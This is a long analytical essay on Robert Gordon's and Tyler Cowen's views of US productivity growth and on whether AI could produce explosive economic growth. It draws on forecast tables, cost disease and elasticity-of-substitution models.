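Without a deadline, the theory can also explain any result. Firms are now reorganising around AI, so a believer could attribute weak growth in 2030 to unrecorded investment and strong growth to the gains from that investment. A testable forecast would name a technology, a date and a figure, for example that AI will raise US TFP growth to an average of at least 2 per cent a year from 2027 to 2031, compared with 0.8 per cent in 2025. Lower growth would then count against the theory.

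## Robert Gordon's case that the computer revolution was temporary

Robert Gordon believes that computers gave productivity one temporary boost, which had largely ended by 2004. He accepts that innovation continues, but argues that the inventions of the late nineteenth century changed far more of life than computers have, and that growth has been slower since the effects of those earlier inventions ran out. He also publishes forecasts with figures and dates, so readers can compare them with what happened.

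### Inventions that could happen only once

In *Does the ‘New Economy’ Measure up to the Great Inventions* (2000), Gordon groups the main inventions of 1860 to 1900 into five clusters:

- electricity, which brought light, factory motors and later household appliances and air conditioning
- the internal combustion engine, which brought cars, lorries and aircraft, and with them suburbs and supermarkets
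- petroleum, chemicals, plastics and medicines
- communication and entertainment, from the telephone to radio and film
- running water, indoor plumbing and sewers

These inventions took about a century to have their full effect. Gordon (2012), in *Is US economic growth over?*, describes what they replaced. In 1885 the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tonnes of water. City streets were full of horses, each producing 20 to 50 pounds of manure a day. By 1929 most homes in American cities had electricity and running water, and the country had nearly nine motor vehicles for every ten households.

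Many of these changes could happen only once. Travel speeds rose from the pace of a horse to that of the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, and airliners have become no faster since. The United States went from 75 per cent rural to 80 per cent urban. Central heating and air conditioning made rooms comfortable all year, so better temperature control would add little. In Gordon's view, productivity growth slowed after 1970 because these changes were largely complete and what remained were smaller improvements such as regional jets and suburban ring roads.

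Gordon's argument explains well why a wave of growth ends, but it does not show that later waves must be smaller, because any invention stops adding to growth once everyone has it. To support that claim, Gordon compares inventions directly. When he asks audiences whether they would rather give up everything invented since 2002, including Facebook and the iPad, or give up running water and indoor toilets, they laugh because the choice is so easy.

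The comparison is lopsided because it compares an essential service with ten years of consumer gadgets. It also measures how much people value a thing, which can differ greatly from how much it adds to GDP growth. The exercise does show how little those gadgets changed daily life, but it provides no basis for ranking future inventions.

### Why the gains from computers might run out sooner

In 2000, Gordon's argument about computers rested on diminishing returns. The price of a given amount of computing power had fallen by a factor of about 1,700 since 1961, but people still had only 24 hours in a day. His own computer was 60 times as fast as the one he had used in 1983, yet he could not type or think any faster. If a report takes an hour to type and ten seconds to format, a computer ten times as fast saves only nine seconds.

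Gordon reasoned that if the internet had changed this by giving people valuable new uses for computing, purchases should have responded more strongly to falling prices after 1995. He found that they had responded most strongly before 1987. He also thought that much online activity added little to output. Web browsing replaced watching television and often took place at work, and booksellers built websites mainly to defend their sales against Amazon.

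He concluded that the greatest benefits of computers probably lay a decade or more in the past. This was wrong, or at least premature, since productivity growth stayed high for another four years. His evidence that the revival had hardly spread beyond durable goods did not hold up either. (He did acknowledge in the same paper that the figures for 1995–99 were consistent with the start of a new golden age.)

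Gordon later changed part of his explanation. In 2000 he had rejected the historian Paul David's theory that computers, like electric motors, would raise productivity only after a long delay. Gordon (2010), in *Revisiting U. S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century*, attributed the productivity surge of 2001–04 partly to cost-cutting and partly to such a delay. Airport check-in kiosks, for example, barely existed in 2000 and were everywhere by 2005. He forecast there that TFP would grow slightly faster over the next 20 years than in the previous 20, but he still expected American living standards to rise more slowly than at any time in the past two centuries.

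By 2012 Gordon had become more pessimistic, and he wrote that his early scepticism about the "new economy" appeared to have been appropriate. He had been right that the boost would be short, but he had underestimated its size.

Gordon later argued, in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?* (2018), that computers had transformed office work and had little left to change there. Word processors replaced typewriters, spreadsheets replaced mechanical calculators, and databases replaced card catalogues. Google, Amazon and Wikipedia had already reached their present form by 2006. Computers had done much less for construction, transport, education and health care. Gordon's own department at Northwestern had as many support staff in 2013 as in 2002, doing the same jobs.

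Gordon's evidence from prices is weaker. In *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), he points out that the official price of IT equipment, adjusted for performance, fell by 15 per cent a year in 1998 but by barely 1 per cent in 2012. Byrne and colleagues showed that the official indexes missed much of the fall in prices, but this doesn't undermine his argument from diminishing returns, which roughly predicts that productivity growth would slow even if computers kept improving quickly.

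### Productivity growth since 1891

Gordon's long-run figures cover the whole economy, including government, so they are lower than the figures for private business during the IT boom.

| Period | Annual growth of output per hour | Gordon's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1891–1972 | 2.36 per cent | The great inventions spread |
| 1972–96 | 1.38 per cent | Their effects run out |
| 1996–2004 | 2.54 per cent | The internet and e-commerce bring a revival |
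| 2004–13 | 1.33 per cent | The revival ends |

Over the whole period from 1972 to 2013, output per hour grew by 1.59 per cent a year, about 0.8 percentage points less than in the previous eight decades. After 41 years, that gap left output per hour about 27 per cent lower than if the earlier rate had continued.

The revival closed only about 13 per cent of the gap between the productivity trend of 1972–96 and the faster trend of 1948–72. In his 2012 paper, Gordon calculated that output per hour would have been about $50 on the slower trend and about $83 on the faster one. The actual figure was about $54.

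The slowdown is clear whichever dates one chooses. In 2018 Gordon reported that output per hour grew by 2.82 per cent a year in 1920–70, 1.75 per cent in 1970–2006 and 0.97 per cent in 2006–16.

It is harder to show that the great inventions explain the pattern. Some of the slowdown comes from education. Gordon cites estimates by Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz that rising education added about 0.35 percentage points a year to growth from 1890 to 1970 and 0.26 points from 1980 to 2005. The difference accounts for about 0.1 points of the 0.8-point slowdown.

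The timing of the inventions also fits the growth record only loosely. Income per person grew slowly between 1906 and 1928, just when electricity, cars and plumbing were reaching American cities. Gordon calls this a puzzle and suspects the figures are wrong. His own estimates put the fastest TFP growth in 1928–50, half a century or more after Edison's light bulb.

Evidence from other countries partly supports him. Productivity growth in Western Europe and in the richer economies of East Asia also fell sharply after 1970, as one would expect if the gains from the same inventions had been exhausted there. But neither region had a revival after 1996, even though both could buy the same computers. In 2010 Gordon suggested that local conditions, such as planning rules that keep many European shops small, might explain the difference between the United States and Europe. If so, the gain from a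 technology depends partly on how a country uses it, and a weak effect so far does not prove that the technology cannot raise productivity further.

In 1920–70, the best half-century in Gordon's figures, total US output grew by 3.7 per cent a year. A growth explosion of 30 per cent a year would be about eight times as fast. Anyone who expects one has to explain why the next technology will do so much more than electricity, the combustion engine and modern chemistry did together. They usually answer that machines will replace people in nearly all work, which none of those inventions did.

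### How much of the forecast comes from innovation

Gordon is best known for forecasting that growth in the disposable income of the bottom 99 per cent of Americans could fall to 0.2 per cent a year. He attributes most of the fall to what he calls headwinds, and in his 2014 paper he estimates the size of four of them.

Demography lowers growth because the large generation born between 1946 and 1964 is retiring, so the average person works fewer hours. Education stops adding to growth once most people stay in school as long as they are likely to. The share of young people finishing high school rose from less than 10 per cent in 1900 to 80 per cent in 1970, and has changed little since. Inequality matters because the incomes of the bottom 99 per cent grew about half a percentage point a year more slowly than average incomes between 1993 and 2012. Government debt will eventually require higher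 taxes or lower benefits, though Gordon admits that his estimate of debt's effect is arbitrary.

Only some of these headwinds affect output, so the table separates his forecast for disposable income from those for output per person and output per hour. All figures are percentage points of annual growth.

| | Disposable income of the bottom 99 per cent | Output per person | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
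| Growth from 1891 to 2007 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Slower innovation since 1972 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Education | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Demography | −0.3 | −0.3 | |
| Inequality | −0.5 | | |
| Government debt | −0.2 | | |
| Forecast | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

(Gordon uses a slightly larger figure for education when he forecasts output per hour.)

Slower innovation accounts for a third of the fall in disposable income growth, just over half of the fall in growth of output per person, and two thirds of the fall in productivity growth. Forecasts of a growth explosion concern output, so most of the pessimism in Gordon's case that bears on them rests on his view of technology. An ageing population would also hinder growth much less if machines could replace workers on a large scale.

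Technology had a smaller role in the 2012 version. Gordon started from the previous two decades' growth rate of 1.8 per cent a year and assumed that innovation would continue at the same pace. He attributed the whole fall to 0.2 per cent to six headwinds, including globalisation and energy costs. He said he had picked 0.2 per cent for "shock value", because it was Britain's growth rate between 1300 and 1700, and that the particular numbers did not matter.

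Many readers misread Gordon's argument. *No More Growth* (2012), a response from ITIF, a US technology policy think tank, took his thesis to be that US productivity growth was essentially over. Gordon's title encouraged that reading by referring to "faltering innovation", and he reversed the emphasis in 2014. He also pointed out that his forecast didn't require innovation to slow any further. It assumed the average pace of 1972–2013, less an allowance for education.

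That average includes the revival of 1996–2004, so the forecast allows for another boost of the same size at some point in the following 40 years. A few years of rapid growth would therefore not refute the forecast.

### Whether anyone can foresee inventions

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and a colleague of Gordon's at Northwestern, thinks history is a bad guide to future technology. In Gordon's account of his argument, new instruments lead to discoveries that nobody could have predicted. Louis Pasteur could not have developed the germ theory of disease without the improved microscopes of the 1820s. Scientists now have DNA sequencing, powerful computers and almost instant access to existing knowledge, so Mokyr expects further breakthroughs.

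Gordon replied in 2014 that people have often foreseen technology 50 or 100 years ahead. In 1863 the novelist Jules Verne imagined a Paris of 1960 with petrol-driven cars and elevated trains. By 1875 inventors knew they were close to the telephone and the electric light. In 1900 the *Ladies' Home Journal* predicted air conditioning, ready meals and photographs sent by wire. The New York World's Fair of 1939–40 displayed television and the motorways of the 1950s. In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener described machines that would learn from experience and make factory workers not worth hiring.

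Gordon then looked at what people were predicting in 2014: medical advances, small robots and 3D printing, big data, and driverless vehicles. He judged them all minor by comparison. A driverless lorry, for example, still needs someone to carry the parcels to the door. Companies used big data mostly for marketing, where one firm's gain is largely another's loss.

Gordon's examples show that some long-range forecasts come true, but he selected them with hindsight. The same magazine article also predicted strawberries the size of baseballs. A proper test would also count the important inventions that forecasters missed. Gordon concedes that the 1939 World's Fair gave no hint of computers and that the whole digital revolution came as a surprise, so someone using his method that year would have left out the main source of new technology for the rest of the century. Wiener did foresee the digital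 revolution, but his forecast is closer to what optimists expect from AI than to what Gordon expects.

In 2018 Gordon gave a different reply to Mokyr, who had written that technology could change life in the foreseeable future as much as it had in the 150 years since the American Civil War. Gordon took the foreseeable future to be 50 years. Productivity had grown by about 2 per cent a year since the war, so fitting the same total growth into a third of the time would require 6 per cent a year, which he did not consider credible.

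The arithmetic is correct, but Gordon chose the 50-year horizon. He also uses measured productivity to judge how much life changes, although he argues elsewhere that GDP left out much of the benefit of the great inventions. Mokyr could be right about daily life even if growth never comes near 6 per cent.

Gordon has a stronger case against Brynjolfsson and McAfee, who wrote in their 2014 book *The Second Machine Age* that technology had reached an "inflection point". He complained that optimists rarely gave dates or growth rates, and that some of the book's examples were old, such as sending a file by e-mail instead of handing over a disk, which was progress in 1993. He argued that if technological change had been accelerating, productivity should have grown faster in 2003–13 than in the decade before, but it grew more slowly.

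### How the forecasts have done

Gordon's 2010 forecast covers the years from 2007 to 2027, and his 2014 forecast covers the 25 to 40 years after 2007.

| Annual growth | 2010 forecast | 2014 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, whole economy | 1.7 per cent | 1.3 per cent |
| Output per hour, private business outside farming | 2.05 per cent | |
| Output per person | 1.5 per cent | 0.9 per cent |

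Output per hour in nonfarm business has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since the end of 2007 (1.5 per cent up to 2019 and 2.1 per cent after that), so the 2010 forecast was too optimistic.

Gordon's 2014 forecast of 1.3 per cent productivity growth covers the whole economy. In 2010 he expected productivity to grow about a third of a percentage point faster in business than in the economy as a whole, so the forecast corresponds to about 1.6 per cent for business. That is very close to actual growth up to 2019 and to the average since 2007, but about half a point too low for the years since 2019. For output per person, even 0.9 per cent looked optimistic at first. Gordon's 2018 figures, which count only people aged 16 and over, show growth of 0.35 per cent a year from 2006 to 2016.

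This is a good record by the standards of productivity forecasting. Gordon achieved it mostly by assuming that the future would resemble the average of the past four decades, a method that fails when the trend changes. By 1996 productivity growth had been slow for 24 years, and anyone who projected that rate forward would have missed the revival. Someone who judged the great inventions by their early results would have made a similar mistake, since output per hour grew by only 0.68 per cent a year between 1872 and 1891.

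Gordon therefore had good evidence in 2014 that growth was not accelerating, but much weaker evidence that it would not accelerate later. The second claim depends on his judgement of particular technologies, and AI has been the most important of these since 2014.

### Gordon on artificial intelligence

In 2018 Gordon expected AI to replace jobs in a "steady, evolutionary way". He regarded AI as nothing new, since Amazon had long recommended books and customers were used to talking to automated phone lines. In a 2016 survey of large companies, managers said that big data and advanced analytics had so far raised revenue or cut costs by less than 1 per cent.

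Gordon was even less impressed by robots. In a 2015 contest held by the Pentagon's research agency, the winning robot took 45 minutes to do chores that a person could do in five or ten. He liked to look for robots in places other than factories and warehouses, a game he called "find the robot", and he never found one in a shop, hotel or hospital.

Gordon's observations were reasonable at the time and a useful check on the more alarming forecasts. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated in 2013 that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Gordon took this as a prediction that the jobs would disappear within 20 years, and replied that the economy had added 10 million jobs in the four years since. However, he was writing before AI systems could hold a conversation or write working software, so his examples are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

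Gordon still held this view in March 2025. In *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*, a report by the American business radio programme Marketplace, he said that AI would raise productivity but was "not going to be a revolution". He doubted that it could automate a large enough share of tasks to make much difference to the whole economy. Brynjolfsson, who has a bet with him on productivity growth in the 2020s, cited his own finding that an AI assistant had made customer service agents as much as 34 per cent more productive. Brynjolfsson expects AI to raise productivity much faster than electricity did, because people need no special equipment or skills to use it. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs said that AI's effects on the whole economy still looked negligible.

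Gordon could be right even if Brynjolfsson's figure is correct. If AI made people 34 per cent more productive in a tenth of all work, output per hour would rise by about 3.4 per cent, or about a third of a percentage point a year over ten years. To add a full point a year for ten years, it would have to produce gains of that size in about 30 per cent of all work.

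## Tyler Cowen's case for stagnation, recovery and slow acceleration

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, shares most of Gordon's view of the past. Both think the great inventions had delivered most of their gains by the early 1970s. But Cowen expected IT to end the slow growth that followed, and he now expects AI to raise annual growth by only about half a percentage point.

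### The Great Stagnation

In *The Great Stagnation*, a short e-book from January 2011, Cowen argued that the United States had grown fast by picking "low-hanging fruit". He meant free land, powerful inventions and bright children with little schooling.

The argument about schooling, which Gordon also makes, is the strongest. The argument about land is weak because cheap land had run out by about 1900, far too early to explain a slowdown in 1973.

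On inventions, Cowen cited the physicist Jonathan Huebner, who divided the number of innovations each year by world population and found that the ratio peaked in 1873. A Cato Institute review objects that any number of people can use the same invention, so the total matters more than the ratio. The ratio fell by about 60 per cent while world population quadrupled, so the yearly number of innovations rose by about 60 per cent.

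Cowen's main evidence was median income, the income of a family in the middle of the distribution. Cowen (2011) wrote in *Innovation Is Doing Little for Incomes*, a New York Times column, that median income more than doubled between 1947 and 1973 after inflation, but rose only 22 per cent between 1973 and 2004. He calculated that if it had kept growing at the earlier rate, it would have been more than $90,000 by 2011, instead of about $50,000.

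Median income can slow because the economy grows more slowly or because families in the middle get a smaller share. The sociologist Lane Kenworthy separated the two, in figures that appear in Asymptosis' *It's Not the Innovation, It's the Distribution. Lane Kenworthy on Tyler Cowen*:

| Annual growth after inflation | 1947–73 | 1973–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per family | 2.6 per cent | 1.7 per cent |
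| Median family income | 2.7 per cent | 0.7 per cent |

Growth of median income fell by 2 percentage points, but growth of GDP per family fell by only 0.9 points. More than half of the slowdown in median income therefore came from a change in who received the gains. The $90,000 figure also mostly reflects that change. Kenworthy puts median family income at $64,000 in 2007 and finds that it would have been around $90,000 if it had kept pace with GDP per family. If it had kept growing at its earlier rate, it would have reached about $125,000.

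Cowen's explanation was that recent innovations benefit relatively few people. Brynjolfsson's was that new technology raises the pay of skilled workers and hurts less educated people (Econlib 2011). If Brynjolfsson is right, IT may have held back median income while raising total output. Median income is therefore a poor guide to how much IT adds to growth, although it does show how few families benefited.

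### Enjoyment without revenue

Cowen devoted a chapter to the objection that the internet was transforming the economy. He replied that it gave people a lot of enjoyment but produced little revenue and few jobs. The iPod had created fewer than 14,000 American jobs, Google employed 20,000 people and Twitter 300. In his review of the book, also titled *The Great Stagnation*, the journalist Ezra Klein (2011) quotes Cowen's view that the big technological gains were coming in "revenue-deficient sectors".

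The shortage of revenue is better evidence for Cowen than the shortage of jobs, because a free service adds so little to measured output. By contrast, CEPR (2011), a left-leaning Washington think tank, argued that large gains from few workers are a sign of high productivity. If a company earns the same revenue with half the staff, its output per hour doubles.

Cowen also looked at the internet mainly from the consumer's side. The Cato reviewer complains that he hardly considered firms that use it to cut their costs, such as online retailers. The omission is serious because industries that used IT heavily accounted for much of the productivity revival after 1995.

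### Where Cowen parts from Gordon

Cowen ended the book optimistically. He believed that the next great technology, the internet, had already arrived but people had not yet learned to use it well. He expected growth to recover once organisations rebuilt themselves around it instead of adding it to their old ways of working. He predicted several times that this would happen within twenty years, or by about 2031. Klein thought this optimism was the weakest part of the book, "little more than a loose assertion", because Cowen gave no clear reason to expect more low-hanging fruit.

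In a 2016 review of Gordon's book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Cowen wrote that Gordon is "probably right about the past, but wrong about the future" (quoted in his Marginal Revolution post *My review of Robert Gordon's Rise and Fall of American Growth*, 2016). Like Mokyr, Cowen doubted that anyone can foresee inventions, since X-rays, lasers and transistors had surprised almost everyone. He also thought Gordon had overlooked how many more talented people around the world could now contribute to innovation.

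Cowen then brought up Gordon's 2003 essay *Exploding Productivity Growth*, which Gordon does not mention in his book. In it, Gordon predicted that US productivity would grow by 2.2 to 2.8 per cent a year for two decades, most likely by 2.5 per cent. Productivity grew by only about 1.5 per cent a year for most of that period. Gordon had been too pessimistic in 2000 and was too optimistic three years later, which supports Cowen's doubts about long-range productivity forecasts, including his own.

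### Signs of recovery

By late 2020 Cowen thought he could see the stagnation ending. That October, Cowen (2020) suggested in *It's getting better and worse at the same time* that the end might come when people were most upset, because people tend to dislike change even when it later proves good for them. Public discontent is a weak test of whether stagnation is ending, especially during a pandemic, when people have other reasons to be upset.

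He gave more specific evidence in the following months. Marginal Revolution's *Is the Great Stagnation over?* (2020), from November, lists the first working mRNA vaccine, Apple's M1 chip, a SpaceX launch and GPT-3, an early large language model. He concluded then, "We are not there yet". In December he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *What might an end to the Great Stagnation consist of?* (2020) that stagnation was "almost certainly" over in the biomedical sciences, but he was less sure about the rest of the economy. He thought TFP growth might reach 5 per cent or more in 2021, its highest ever, and stay very high for another two years, but added that this would not prove a lasting change.

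Cowen went further at a panel in April 2021, which Pethokoukis transcribes in *Tyler Cowen on the end of the Great Stagnation*. Cowen said the stagnation was probably ending, and he named the internet, computers and computing power as the new general-purpose technologies.

Productivity growth soon fell short of what the optimists had expected. In *(Un)Happy 50th Anniversary of the Great Stagnation! But There's Hope!*, Pethokoukis (2023) cites a paper by Gordon and Hassan Sayed, who found that the pandemic surge in productivity came entirely from businesses whose staff could work remotely. Cowen had predicted that remote work would raise productivity, so he was partly right. But firms can send office staff home only once, so the change raises the level of productivity without lastingly raising its growth rate.

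Cowen had also warned at the panel that much of the coming progress might not appear in GDP. A malaria vaccine would save many lives but add almost nothing to US output, and solar panels mainly prevent damage. He may well be right, but then someone could believe the stagnation had ended without expecting GDP to grow faster.

### Why AI would raise growth slowly

In the February post *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) lists his reasons for expecting gradual change. He says he is about as optimistic about AI's abilities as the people who build it, and his reasons don't depend on doubts about the technology.

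His first reason is cost disease, an idea from the economists William Baumol and William Bowen. A string quartet still takes four players as long to perform as it did two centuries ago, so its productivity hardly rises. But the players' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they will find other work. So concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods, and if people keep attending, concerts take up a growing share of spending. The industries with the slowest productivity growth can thus come to dominate the economy.

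Cowen names government, higher education, health care and nonprofits as likely slow adopters. He estimated in a May 2026 keynote that these sectors make up 40 to 50 per cent of US GDP (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*).

Suppose that both halves of an economy would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI, and that AI adds 1 percentage point to growth in only one half. AI initially adds half a point to overall growth, raising it to 2.5 per cent. This contribution may later shrink, because the half that uses AI becomes cheaper and its share of spending may fall. The table shows how much AI adds to overall growth if buyers purchase equal quantities from each half, whatever the prices.

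| | AI adds 1 point a year to one half | AI adds 10 points a year to one half |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 points | 5 points |
| After 10 years | 0.5 points | 2.8 points |
| After 20 years | 0.5 points | 1.3 points |
| After 30 years | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |

With a gain of 10 points a year, the half that uses AI shrinks from 50 to 6 per cent of spending in 30 years, so even very fast progress there adds little to overall growth by then. But the assumption about buyers is extreme. If they switched towards what had become cheap, the share would fall more slowly or even rise.

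Even on this assumption, cost disease doesn't produce Cowen's forecast. In the right-hand column, AI adds several points a year to growth for the first decade, and after 30 years output is 3.4 times its starting level, compared with 1.8 times without AI. Coey (2025), in *Beware arguments from cost disease*, similarly objects that overall growth can be weak because of cost disease even while large parts of the economy change radically and living standards rise a lot. He thinks the important question is how much AI will raise productivity in each sector. If 40 to 50 per cent of the economy gains nothing, Cowen has to assume that AI adds no more than about 1 point a year in the rest to get half a point of extra growth overall.

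His argument for this relies on bottlenecks. Even if AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new medicines still depends on how fast the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, can approve them. Other bottlenecks include energy shortages and employees who hate AI. Cowen argues in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) that such bottlenecks matter more as AI gets stronger.

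Cowen also uses the O-ring model, in which the worst performer determines how well a team does. In basketball, for example, opponents can keep attacking the weakest defender. He expects people to become the weak performers in teams that include AI, so that much of the extra intelligence of better models goes to waste. He adds that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, which suggests to him that intelligence alone does not raise productivity much.

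Cowen also argues that new technologies usually spread more slowly than even well-informed observers expect, and that electricity arguably took up to 40 years. Another of his reasons is the long record of growth near 2 per cent a year, though he admits he cannot explain it. He adds that market prices at the time did not suggest that investors expected a rapid transformation.

### Half a percentage point a year

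Cowen calls his estimate that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth "very much a guess". He has kept to that figure since late 2024. In his 2026 keynote he forecast that AI would raise US growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent, and said this would be enough to bring the national debt under control.

| | 2 per cent a year | 2.5 per cent a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output after 10 years | 1.22 times | 1.28 times | 5 per cent |
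| Output after 30 years | 1.81 times | 2.10 times | 16 per cent |
| Output after 40 years | 2.21 times | 2.69 times | 22 per cent |

Cowen says that compounding will make the world very different within a few decades. But after 30 years the extra growth puts the economy only about seven years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The change he predicts depends more on benefits that GDP doesn't capture. In Sana's podcast interview *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, he gives the example of a cure for pancreatic cancer, whose value would barely show up in the growth rate. He expects each year to feel fairly normal, and people to look back after 30 years and find everything changed.

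Cowen's precedent for a gain of half a percentage point a year is the IT boom. He told Sana that better software and inventory management raised US productivity growth by about that much between 1995 and 1998. Oliner and Sichel's figures suggest that he is roughly right about the gain from using IT, although productivity growth as a whole rose by about a full point. The boom shows that a gain of half a point is possible, but it faded within a decade, so it gives no reason to think the gain from AI will last for the 30 or 40 years that Cowen expects. If AI added half a point a year for only nine years, output would end up about 4.5 per cent higher than it would have been without AI.

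### AI that replaces the bottleneck

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged Cowen on these points at a conference in 2024. Patel argued that cost disease arises because workers are scarce, and that AI could supply every barbershop and restaurant with a thousand times as many. Cowen replied that labour is only one input among several. He gave the example of sub-Saharan Africa, most of which still lacks reliable clean water although the knowledge needed to provide it is not scarce.

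His reply works well for inputs that AI cannot simply supply, such as electricity or the time it takes to see whether a drug is safe, but less well where the bottleneck is work done by people, because AI may be able to take over that work too.

Joel Hellermark, founder of the software company Sana, raised this possibility in the Sana interview, suggesting that autonomous agents would remove people from whole processes, such as those in call centres. Cowen agreed that call centres would be much more fully automated within ten years, but said they were a small part of the economy. When Hellermark asked whether AI systems could solve their own bottlenecks, Cowen said some sectors would run entirely on AI, but most of the economy would not for the next 20 or 30 years. People would still have to do physical work, take legal responsibility, persuade others and deal with politics. He also expects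 AI to create millions of jobs running experiments, because simulations cannot test most new scientific ideas.

These answers are mostly about timing. A new firm built around AI need not wait for an old one to reorganise, and Cowen expects start-ups to displace established institutions, though he thinks this can take a generation. A delay that long is plausible for hospitals and universities, where regulation and public funding protect incumbents, but less so for the other half of the economy, where his estimate allows a gain of only about 1 point a year. Capable robots would also weaken his argument considerably, since so much of it relies on the need for human bodies.

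### More minds

In Jones's growth models, more people means more ideas, so Patel asked why billions of additional AI minds would not produce explosive growth. Cowen thinks such models rely too heavily on a single factor. The world has far more educated and prosperous people than it used to, he said, yet many fields had become less innovative until very recently. Renaissance Florence produced extraordinary art with only about 60,000 inhabitants. In his view, progress depends on the quality of the best people and institutions.

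Florence shows that a small population can achieve a great deal, but a larger one might have achieved more. Patel then asked whether the world could have reached its present level of wealth with a tenth of its people. Cowen said no, arguing that population decline does great damage while population growth brings no proportional gain. He gave little evidence for this asymmetry. His answer also fits poorly with his 2016 review of Gordon, in which he cited the growing number of people able to innovate as a reason for optimism.

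### What smooth growth can prove

Patel also asked what Cowen would have told a farmer in 2000 BC who heard that growth would one day reach 2 per cent a year. Cowen answered that he and the farmer would have agreed it would take a long time. They would have been right, but anyone who projected the growth rate of the farmer's time would eventually have been badly wrong.

Growth has also been less steady at 2 per cent than Cowen's post suggests. He told Sana that, as far as the imperfect figures show, US growth was often below 1 per cent in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The record since then is a good reason to distrust a confident forecast of 20 per cent, as Cowen argues. But he cannot explain why growth has been so steady, so he cannot rule out that machines able to do most human work would change the rate.

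China fits his view less well, because its economy grew by about 10 per cent a year for decades. Cowen replied that it had started from an income of about $200 a head and is still only a middle-income country. Rapid growth is easier for a poor country that can copy technology from richer ones. Even so, China shows that when better technology is already available, a very large society can reorganise its work much faster than Cowen expects Americans to.

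Other economists who take bottlenecks seriously expect more growth than Cowen does. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, but think 4 to 5 per cent is a reasonable baseline. Cowen told Sana that he would raise his estimate immediately if he saw inefficient institutions working as hard as they could to adopt AI, though he thinks this highly unlikely.

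## How far cheap computing can replace other inputs

Cowen argues from examples such as drug approval and clean water. Economists who model automation treat the same problem more generally, by asking how far cheap computing can replace labour and other inputs that stay scarce. In the simplest route to a growth explosion, computing replaces these inputs until output can grow as fast as firms can build machines, even if research doesn't speed up.

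### An economy that runs on machines

Today, a firm that keeps adding machines eventually runs out of people to use them, so each extra machine adds less than the last. If machines could do all the work, including making more machines, that limit would disappear, and doubling the number of machines would double output.

If machines replaced every worker, growth would depend on how productive the machines were and how much of their output people reinvested. Suppose that $3 worth of machines produces $1 of output a year, owners invest 20 per cent of output in new machines, and 5 per cent of the machines wear out each year. Investment adds 6.7 per cent to the stock of machines and wear removes 5 per cent, so the stock and output both grow by about 1.7 per cent a year. Replacing every worker therefore doesn't guarantee a growth explosion. For output to grow by 30 per cent a year at the same rate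 of investment, $3 worth of machines would have to produce $5.25 of output a year, about five times as much.

Progress in computing could in principle cause a growth explosion, because a dollar of investment buys more computing capacity every year. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014. But production also needs labour, energy and materials, which have not become cheaper nearly as fast.

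### Why the elasticity decides the result

Suppose computing becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, firms use about 5 per cent more computing for each hour of labour, so computing's share of their costs falls. If the elasticity is 1.25, they use about 12.5 per cent more, and its share rises.

Nordhaus puts this into a growth model with two inputs: labour, and "information capital" that improves at a constant, rapid rate. People save a fixed share of output and invest it in more information capital. Output then grows as follows:

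> Growth of output = capital's income share × (improvement in capital + growth of the capital stock) + labour's income share × growth of labour

Over time the elasticity changes the income shares, and with them the growth rate.

| Elasticity between information capital and labour | Capital's share of income | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Falls towards zero | Output per person stops growing |
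| Exactly 1 | Stays the same | Steady |
| Above 1 | Rises towards 100 per cent | Rises without limit |

(Growth stops in the first case because the model leaves out every other kind of technical progress.)

With an elasticity above 1, the economy ends up consisting almost entirely of information capital that produces more information capital. Because that capital keeps improving, each unit yields more output to reinvest, and growth speeds up. In Nordhaus's simulation, where information capital improves by 10 per cent a year, the labour force is constant and the elasticity is 1.25, growth still takes about 70 years to explode. By year 80, wages are rising by 200 per cent a year, although labour receives only a tiny share of income.

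### What free computing would add

When the elasticity is below 1, even an unlimited supply of computing has a limited effect, and a short calculation gives its size. Let A be the quantity of the tasks that computers do, B the quantity of everything else, Y total output and e the elasticity. The usual formula for combining them is:

> Y^(−k) = A^(−k) + B^(−k), where k = (1 − e)/e

If e is below 1, k is positive.

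1. In a competitive market, the automated tasks' share of costs, s, equals (A/Y)^(−k). The share of everything else, 1 − s, equals (B/Y)^(−k).
2. If the automated tasks become free and unlimited, A^(−k) shrinks to zero, and new output simply equals B.
3. Step 1 gives B as a multiple of the old output: B = Y × (1 − s)^(−1/k).

Since 1/k equals e/(1 − e), the result is:

> New output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−e/(1 − e))

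| Share of costs that becomes free | Output multiplies by, if e = 0.5 | Output multiplies by, if e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 1.02 | 1.005 |
| 50 per cent | 2 | 1.19 |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 1.8 |
| 99 per cent | 100 | 3.2 |

In one of Jones's illustrations, unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent, with software making up about 2 per cent of the US economy. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's paper, reports another. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which the example takes to be half of all inputs, GDP would rise by 19 per cent.

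The software figure fits an elasticity of 0.5 in the formula, and the cognitive labour figure fits 0.2. The difference hardly matters for software but matters a great deal for cognitive labour, because free cognitive labour would double GDP if the elasticity were 0.5.

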